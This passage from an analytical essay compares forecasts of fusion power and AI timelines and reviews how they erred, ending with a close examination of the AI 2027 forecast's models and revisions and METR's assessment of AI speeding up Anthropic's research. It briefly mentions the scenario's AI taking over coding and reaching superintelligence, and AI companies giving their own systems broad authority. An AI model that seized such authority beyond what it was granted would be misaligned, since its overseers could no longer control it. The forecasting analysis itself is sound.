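| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

Over thirty years, the predicted wait for fusion power fell by a year and a half, and the predicted date became 29 years later. The joke that fusion is always the same number of years away was wrong about the number but nearly right about the lack of progress. In the last decade of that period, however, the predicted date didn't move.

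The data are weak, though. About a dozen of the entries are versions of the joke, including a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, which is counted as a 50-year forecast. Another entry is a 20-year forecast dated 2005 and taken from Dean's history, but in that history the 1990 committee set the 2025 target, 35 years ahead. Takeda and colleagues also coded the 2035 date for ITER's deuterium-tritium plasma as the date of a demonstration plant, and they counted a statement that no company would power a grid until the 2030s "at the earliest" as an eight-year forecast.

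They found no statistically significant straight-line trend for either kind of plant, but curves that rise and fall fit significantly better. The rise and fall remains when the jokes are excluded, with the entries for demonstration plants averaging about 20 years up to 2000, 29 years from 2004 to 2012 and 19 years from 2016.

Individual forecasts made over a longer period vary too. In 1968 the physicist David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or 25 to 35 years away in all, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. The demonstration plant was 22 years away under Logic III in 1976 and 35 years away in the 1990 committee's forecast. Commonwealth's 2018 promise was for 15 years.

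A letter in Physics Today proposes a different rule, that the expected wait is about as long as the time already spent. After 20 years fusion was 20 years away, and after 30 years it was 30. This is an extreme case of the power law from the section on software. If a project that has lasted *t* years has an even chance of lasting at least another *t*, the exponent *a* is 1 and the average wait is infinite. The rule fits some forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s but not recent ones. By 2022 researchers had worked on fusion for about 70 years, but that year's forecasts ranged from 8 to 28 years. The letter also points out that people once told the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

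### The three corrections in 1976 and 2006

A forecaster can use the overruns of nuclear projects to apply the first view to Logic III's 22-year schedule and to the ten years that ITER's members expected in 2006. Nobody had those overrun figures in 1976, so this tests the method rather than the judgment of the 1976 forecasters.

| | Demonstration plant, forecast in 1976 | ITER first plasma, forecast in 2006 |
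|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1998 | 2016 |
| Record of nuclear projects, P50 | 2007 | 2020 |
| Record of nuclear projects, P80 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Record of nuclear projects, 95% chance | 2034 | 2032 |
| Buffer in the plan | 2004, the planners' own delayed case | 2018 (P50) and 2020 (P80), with the invented plant's risks |
| Situation in late 2026 | Not built | Expected in 2034 |

The record gave the best forecast for ITER, but even its 95% date was two years too early. The change of milestone explains part of that gap. The buffer did worse, because the invented plant's risks can add at most ten years, and ITER is 18 years behind the date set in 2006. Fission reactors also had predecessors to copy, which supports the proposal to compare fusion plants with equally novel projects.

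Neither method suits the 1976 plan, because both assume that the programme goes ahead. The forecaster needed the chance that Congress would keep raising the budget for two decades. If, for example, that chance was 25%, and the programme had a 40% chance of meeting the 1998 date if funded and a 2% chance if underfunded, the overall chance was 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 11.5%. The outside view could still have helped to estimate the chance of sustained funding, if the forecaster had asked how often governments had kept up such increases before.

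The US magnetic fusion budget grew about 4.5-fold after inflation between 1974 and 1977. Anyone who extended that trend in 1976 would have wrongly expected more money than Logic III required.

Even the trend in performance, which looks more solid, could continue only if somebody built a larger machine, and nobody did. The 1995 panel noted that the fusion power produced in experiments had risen 100-million-fold in 20 years, which means it doubled about every nine months. Experiments then produced about 10 megawatts, less than six doublings short of ITER's 500 megawatts, so at that rate one would have reached ITER's level around 1999. By 2006, the projected date depended on which years were used. Spreading the same growth over 1975 to 2006 gives about 2013, while the previous ten years alone, with almost no growth, give no date.

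ITER's current schedule, set in 2024, allows ten years to the start of research and 15 to deuterium-tritium operation. Applying the same nuclear overruns gives a P50 date of 2038 and a P80 date of 2044 for the start of research, and 2045 and about 2055 for deuterium-tritium operation. These dates may be too late, because the schedule already includes more time for testing and commissioning than the previous one.

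## AI forecasts made before 2025: too early, then too late

Nearly every dated promise about fusion was too early, which would justify adding time to a new one. But artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts have missed in both directions. In the 1950s and 1960s, several leading researchers expected machines with general intelligence decades too soon. By the early 2020s, many forecasters probably expected them too late, and the date in one widely followed forecast moved twelve years earlier in a single year.

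### What Simon predicted

In a 1957 lecture, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. They said that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements.

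IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, an overrun of 300%. Simon and Newell had allowed for only one exception, a rule against computers, which doesn't explain the delay. Deep Blue relied on far more computing power than anyone had in 1967. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

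Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early AI forecasts against their original sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The forecast is less sweeping in context, because Simon was describing what would be technically possible and expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. Even so, machines could not do every kind of human work by 1980 or 1985.

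In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his estimate of the remaining time grew from 16 years to 24.

The famous quotations make the field look more optimistic than it was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. If the middle group's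 answers were spread evenly, the median forecast was about 2014, which was still too early, but by much less than the best-known predictions.

### Ninety-five recorded predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to one year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date when a source reported several. He also interpreted vague phrases such as "during this century".

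Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern in how far ahead they put AI. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill and that everyone should be much less certain about when AI will arrive. They found no support for the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

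The data have several weaknesses. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection, has only 65 predictions because the editors removed duplicates, survey averages and entries that weren't about general AI. They also note that Armstrong's midpoint rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant nearly the same thing. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

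People who publish a forecast date also differ from those who give one only when asked. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people, and the survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, as the selection effect described for megaprojects would suggest.

A collection of forecasts compiled in 2012 also could not show whether forecasters tended to be too early or too late. Human-level AI had not arrived, so every forecast whose date had passed was too early. Even if half the forecasts were too early and half too late, a check in 2012 would have found only the early ones.

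The evidence of unusual optimism is strongest for the founders of the field. All six predictions made before 1980 in the AI Impacts version had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Waits were similar in predictions made before and after 2000.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" replaced such guesses with a calculation. It estimated how much computation training a human-level AI would take, using biological comparisons such as the computing capacity of a human brain. It then estimated the growth of "effective compute", which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecast arrival date is when effective compute reaches the required amount. Cotra's dates centred on the early 2050s.

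Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By then most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, a range that includes 2030, the median date in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Alexander thought the structure of the report had held up well, and traced most of the error to one input.

Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The forecast came close on AI companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation, but it didn't account for the fact that training runs would get longer. Its largest error was on algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later measured about 200%.

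Cotra's 30% was based on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 70% a year. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, whereas a general AI might need advances on several separate problems. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched input.

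These figures let us separate the cautious adjustment from the other errors. Scott Alexander writes that reaching human-level AI in the model requires about a trillion-fold increase in effective compute. The table shows how long that would take at constant rates. The first three rows use Cotra's implied growth in computation alone, about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3).

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillion-fold |
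|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 30% a year, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithms improve 70% a year, as in the image study | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year and computation grows at its actual rate | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's caution accounts for about four of the ten years between the first and last rows, and the choice of an easy task accounts for another five. The actual report gave a later date than the first row partly because Cotra expected growth in computation to slow.

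### A disputed correction

Scott Alexander says that a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson built in 2023 by adding the effect of AI on research itself, gives 2030 once it uses the measured growth rates. In the recalculation, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, those rates alone moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the effective compute required for full automation about 5,000-fold. Crox calls this assumption the more debatable of the two changes.

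So measurement supports a shift of five or six years, and the rest of the shift depends on a judgement of how close current systems are to the target. The measurement is also open to challenge. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the adoption of the Transformer, the design large language models are built on, improvements to their core learning algorithm have totalled less than tenfold since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's figure. On this account, much of the remaining progress came from better training data, new training methods, the ability to handle longer texts and software tuned to particular chips.

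If all these gains let a given amount of computation achieve more, the label makes little difference to how wrong Cotra's date was, but it matters more for the next forecast. Software tuned to a chip can't use more than 100% of the chip's capacity, so a forecaster shouldn't extend gains from tuning indefinitely. The post's writer has no experience training language models and invites corrections, but the argument is a good reason to put a wide range on this input.

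The lack of such a range was a flaw in Cotra's model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated important rates as single values instead of distributions. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. A wider range for algorithmic progress would have raised that chance without changing the central estimate.

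### Other forecasts that moved earlier

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 28 years to ten in two years. If the forecast date had stayed at 2049, the wait would have fallen only to 26 years.

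The other example has a definite outcome. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. The website also accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, so its authors had reason to choose cases of surprisingly fast progress.

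Large surveys of AI researchers have moved the same way. In 2022, the combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. But the 2023 survey also implied a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. The answers evidently depend heavily on how the question is worded, so the 13-year shift between surveys is more informative than either 2060 or 2047.

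Most of these cases are revised forecasts, not confirmed errors. Nobody can yet say how inaccurate the 2049 and 2060 dates were, and the newer dates could be too early. The forecasts of the Olympiad result and of growth in effective compute are firmer evidence, because forecasters can compare them with what happened.

### Why the errors changed direction

One possible explanation is that the early forecasters imagined the remaining steps, while the later ones extrapolated from measured inputs. The table compares this explanation with the main cases, including Moravec's forecast, which came up in the 2023 dialogue.

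| Forecast | Main basis | Date or chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | Judgement | 1967 | 1997 |
| Good, 1962: explosive growth in machine intelligence | Judgement | 1978 | Not met |
| Moravec, 1988: AI equal to the human brain | Computing power | About 2010 | Not met by then |
| Cotra, 2020: human-level AI | Computing power and algorithms | Early 2050s | Most current forecasts are earlier |
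| Metaculus, 2021: general AI | Pooled judgement | 2049 | Date moved to 2033 by 2023 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold medal | Judgement | 2.3% by 2025 | July 2025 |

A forecast's method doesn't determine whether it will be too early or too late. Moravec measured computing power and was too early, while the superforecasters relied on judgement and were too late. Models may still be more accurate overall. Armstrong reports in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that case studies of famous forecasts favoured models over expert judgement. But a model helps only if its target and rates are about right.

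Extending a trend can also produce a forecast that is too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours for the end of the year, but Cotra chose 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. In February a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Cotra then guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

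Rapidly growing investment is another explanation. It explains the superforecasters' error better than Cotra's, because participants in their tournament greatly underestimated how much AI companies would spend on training, while Cotra's spending forecast was close. Spending may still have contributed to Cotra's error indirectly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and test. If so, more spending also sped up algorithmic progress, and a model that forecasts the two separately leaves out this effect.

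But money alone doesn't make forecasts too late. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars a year to billions during the 1980s, mostly by selling programs that copied experts' decisions in narrow fields. General AI did not follow from this growth. A lack of money didn't cause the earliest misses either. Governments made the best-known cuts to AI research in the 1970s, after Simon's ten years had run out. Lack of money is a much better explanation for the failure of the 1976 fusion plan.

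The last explanation is that forecasters had learned to add extra time to their estimates. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers became wary of bold dates after the disappointments of the early 1970s, and that in the 1980s some warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Cotra's report contains the clearest example of this caution, but the caution accounts for less than half of the ten-year gap in the calculation above. There is no comparable evidence about the Metaculus forecasters or the superforecasters, who may simply have underestimated AI.

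A distinction in Armstrong and Sotala's paper explains more. They separate progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work and money, from progress by insight, which nobody can schedule. A forecast based on computing power is sound only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is required. The advances Simon and Good predicted required methods that did not exist. By 2020 developers had a method that kept improving as they added computation, so much of the remaining progress was grind. Neither Cotra nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic who expected AI sooner, could have been sure of this in advance. He argued that if existing methods proved slow, researchers would probably find better ones before the 2050s, but existing methods turned out to be fast.

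Applying the same correction to every forecast would have done badly on this record. Doubling Simon and Newell's ten years gives 1977, still two decades too early for chess, and doubling Cotra's thirty years gives 2080, although the original forecast already looks too late. A forecaster should therefore add time if a forecast depends on a discovery that nobody has made. If a working method is already improving at a measured rate, this record supports the third view's advice to widen the range instead.

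### Driverless cars and wide use

Driverless cars show why forecasters also need to distinguish a first success from wide use. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in high-volume commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, so a forecast that the first such service would open by 2021 would have been right. By 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drove almost all cars.

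In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that such gaps arise partly because developers can make some applications reliable only after seeing them fail in the real world. Mistakes on the road do much more harm than mistakes in a draft report. Learning from failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Narayanan therefore expects AI to change the economy gradually, over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies.

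Cotra agrees that the last job will take a long time to automate, because the most cautious and heavily regulated fields will adopt AI slowly. But Cotra is more concerned with the first dangerous uses, which don't need a regulator's approval. Cotra also thinks AI companies might apply their systems mainly to their own research, in which case the most important effects could come before most businesses have changed much. Narayanan said that evidence of AI companies giving their own systems broad authority would substantially change his view.

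A planner who needs to know when driverless taxis will reach a particular town should therefore forecast separately the time until a service works and the time needed to expand it. The first may follow a measured trend, but expansion involves permits, vehicles and public trust, so the overruns of past transport projects are a better guide to its timing than the speed of AI research.

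## AI 2027: a forecast with an explicit allowance for unknown problems

Unlike the AI forecasts in the previous section, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a separate entry for unforeseen problems. In its scenario, AI takes over the coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. The numerical forecasts are in appendices, as the interviewer notes in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The forecasters have since revised their dates several times and explained why, so readers can see how well the allowance has worked.

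### The event and its conditions

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" for its own use. Such a system could do any coding task that the company's best engineer does. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR, which tests AI systems. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch added their own estimates.

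The dates hold only if there is no large-scale catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant supply chain disruption. Readers can check whether these conditions are met. The buffer covers the separate risk that the technical work contains more steps than the forecasters listed.

### Six named gaps and one unnamed one

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models, and Lifland trusts the "benchmarks and gaps" model more. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and uses a fitted curve to project that AI will match the best humans on it sometime in 2026. The forecasters then listed what such an AI would still be unable to do and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, would close each gap. Each milestone is harder than the one before, so the gaps are closed one after another.

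| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown unknowns | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
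| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Share for unknown unknowns | 13% | 9% | 20% |

The last two rows are only approximate, because medians add up exactly only if the gaps are perfectly correlated. The simulation used a correlation of 0.7, so the median of the total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians. Lifland's estimate of the buffer is also heavily skewed toward long delays. Its 80% range is one to 30 months, and its mean is about 13 months, more than twice the median.

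Lifland's buffer adds 15% to the named gaps. In the hypothetical ten-year plan, 15% would add a year and a half, less than the average delay of two years.

The buffer added less than 5.5 months of calendar time. In the model, AI speeds up its own development, so later gaps close faster than they would have in 2024. Suppose that algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast as in 2024 at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, as in an example by Lifland and Jurkovic. Suppose also that computing power, to which they attribute the other half of progress, keeps growing at its 2024 pace. Lifland's 42.5 months would then take about 28 calendar months, and removing the buffer would save fewer than four of them.

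Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for the size of their buffers, and the text beside FutureSearch's figure repeats the reasoning for a different gap, working without tests. The size of any reserve is a matter of judgment, but they could have checked theirs against how often earlier AI forecasts had left out a step. The buffer also can't be negative, so it doesn't allow for unforeseen shortcuts.

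### From the model's date to the forecaster's date

The forecasters then made a second correction, from the models' dates to all-things-considered ones. The table shows medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Forecaster | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
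| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's model gave December 2028, 44 months after publication. Lifland then moved the forecast to 2030, adding 13 to 24 months, or 30% to 55%, which is several times the buffer inside the model. Most of the allowance for unknown problems was therefore a judgement made after the calculation, and readers can see its size but not how Lifland arrived at it.

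The second correction also made the forecast's conditions less clear. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that the all-things-considered dates took account of geopolitics and the economy, which suggests that they included some chance of a slowdown. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they hadn't thought much about the question before, and that some of them had been assuming this all along. Their all-things-considered dates therefore still make no allowance for deliberate slowdowns.

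### Errors that the buffer was too small to cover

The first large surprise was in the modelling. On 7 May 2025, about a month after publication, Lifland issued a revision that moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest single change, modelling diminishing returns to research more realistically, added eight months. The other model's forecast moved 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. Both shifts were several times larger than the buffer's effect on the calendar date.

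In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models. One of its main targets was the assumption that each doubling of an AI's time horizon, the measure of task length that Cotra forecast for the end of 2026, would take 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a 45% chance. Under this assumption, titotal pointed out, the forecast date barely depends on how capable AI is today.

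Lifland and Jurkovic started from a 15-minute time horizon in March 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten working years. The table shows how long it would take to reach that horizon, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
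|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |

Making the starting AI 60 times weaker delays the date by 27 months in one column and by four months in the other. In the second column the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so the AI would reach even a million-year target before the end of 2028. Lifland had argued in May that a forecaster who lowers the starting point should also lower the chance of accelerating growth, and had made that chance rise with the time horizon. That answers part of the objection, but the date still depends heavily on which curve is right, and adding a few months to the end of the calculation doesn't address that uncertainty.

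The forecasters later found a mistake in their code. The model should have raised the speed of research gradually between the present and the superhuman coder. In their example, research that starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and ends at 8.5 times should be at 1.87 times halfway through, but the code gave 3.06. They estimate that the error made the model's median about nine months too early. Lifland also found a mistake in the reasoning behind the 6.9-month gap for cost and speed. Correct reasoning would have given about eight months from one set of data and 23 from another.

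Software projects have bugs, so a forecaster could have expected some error of this kind without knowing where it was. But only the second correction could cover mistakes in the forecast itself, because the "unknown unknowns" entry was meant for abilities that AI might still lack.

### Later dates in December 2025

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had. With each input at its median, the new model reached a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old time-horizon model with accelerating growth. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference as follows.

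| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | about 1 year |

New evidence, the slower growth of one version of the time horizon, accounted for only 0.6 years of the change. Most of the rest came from limits on progress that the first model had ignored or underestimated. These limits resemble the omitted work in the RAND study of pioneer plants.

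Comparing the 2030 date with the model's December 2028, Lifland wrote that "the former looks more right" and was glad to have lengthened the forecast for unknown unknowns. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so Lifland was judging the original forecast against a newer one by the same author that shared many of its assumptions.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo then allowed for the new model's unknowns in different ways. The model's main milestone was an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap as a superhuman coder. Lifland moved the median for this milestone from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The allowance for mistakes was smaller than before because the group had tested the new model better. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the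 range on both sides, as supporters of the third view recommend, giving a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no general AI even by 2050.

### Grading the scenario

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, a process takes 54% longer than planned. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, an overrun of 33%. The August update put it at 70% to 90%, an overrun of 43% to 11%.

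These percentages average very different results. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a graph the group had shared that turned out to contain an error.

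The result also depends on the choice of average. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories and got 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this approach a worse measure.

A pace below 100% doesn't by itself mean the forecasters were too optimistic. The scenario had a superhuman coder arriving in 2027, but Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030. If progress from April 2025 had stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would have happened around mid-2029.

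### The acceleration that the model gave under 4%

The forecasts moved earlier again from early 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project moved Lifland's median for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid 2030, citing faster growth in time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents. By August, the group's medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively. Halstead had still lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns.

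In November METR published the results of an eleven-week inspection at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The METR team examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

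*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly what counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest in the group, had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the scenario, which had looked too fast in February.

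The update's forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029. The new dates came partly from simple trends, which pointed to a date between mid 2027 and mid 2028. The forecasters also reran the model and kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth between the two dates was slower than in most of the futures they had kept.

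A weakness of filtering a model in this way is that the surviving futures were all unlikely under the model, so the observed acceleration may mean that the model itself is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such an acceleration if it was. After seeing the acceleration, the forecaster should raise the chance that the model is badly wrong to about 65%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but could not reach strong conclusions.

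### How firm the estimate is

METR's figure could be too high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With the same 80% share, 1.4 would mean a speed-up of about 1.3 due to AI. That is the top of the range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Most of the tasks behind the index have clear answers, so the figure may not hold for messier work.

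Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence might make a stronger case than the public evidence, but readers can't check.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is right, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Better algorithms account for only part of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those improvements, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises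 the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Cotra now works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

The August forecast had discounted such reports. In its simplest version, the forecasters took the speed-up that AI gives to coding, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder would keep doubling at a steady rate until the speed-up reached the level of an automated coder. The waiting time is then

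doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)].

Kokotajlo used a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of 4 in April, and the forecasters' correction of the survey trend gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Those figures give nine months, or May 2027. Caution about the staff's answers therefore moved the forecast about a year later. The caution was reasonable, because staff probably overestimate the speed-up and a METR study had found one as low as 1.04. But like Cotra's cautious estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020, it appears to have pushed the forecast in the wrong direction.

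### Which surprises delayed the date

The revisions concern different milestones and overlap, so their sizes can't be added together, but their directions show a pattern.

| What the forecasters learned | When | Effect on their dates |
|---|---|---|
| Research has stronger diminishing returns | May 2025 | 8 to 13 months later |
| The code exaggerated early speed-ups | By December 2025 | about 9 months later |
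| The whole model needed rebuilding | December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later |
| Coding agents were improving faster than expected | April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier |
| Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace | November 2026 | at least a year earlier for Kokotajlo |

Most of the delays came from mistakes in the model, while the largest accelerations came from events. A forecaster who models progress as a list of steps is likely to leave out limits on progress, so an allowance for such omissions should lengthen the forecast. But events in 2026 moved the dates earlier, which a buffer that only adds time cannot represent.

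The pattern may partly reflect which errors people looked for. The 2025 dates seemed startlingly early, so critics searched for errors that had made them too early. After November the forecasters had a reason to search for errors that had made the dates too late, and their next revisions may look different.

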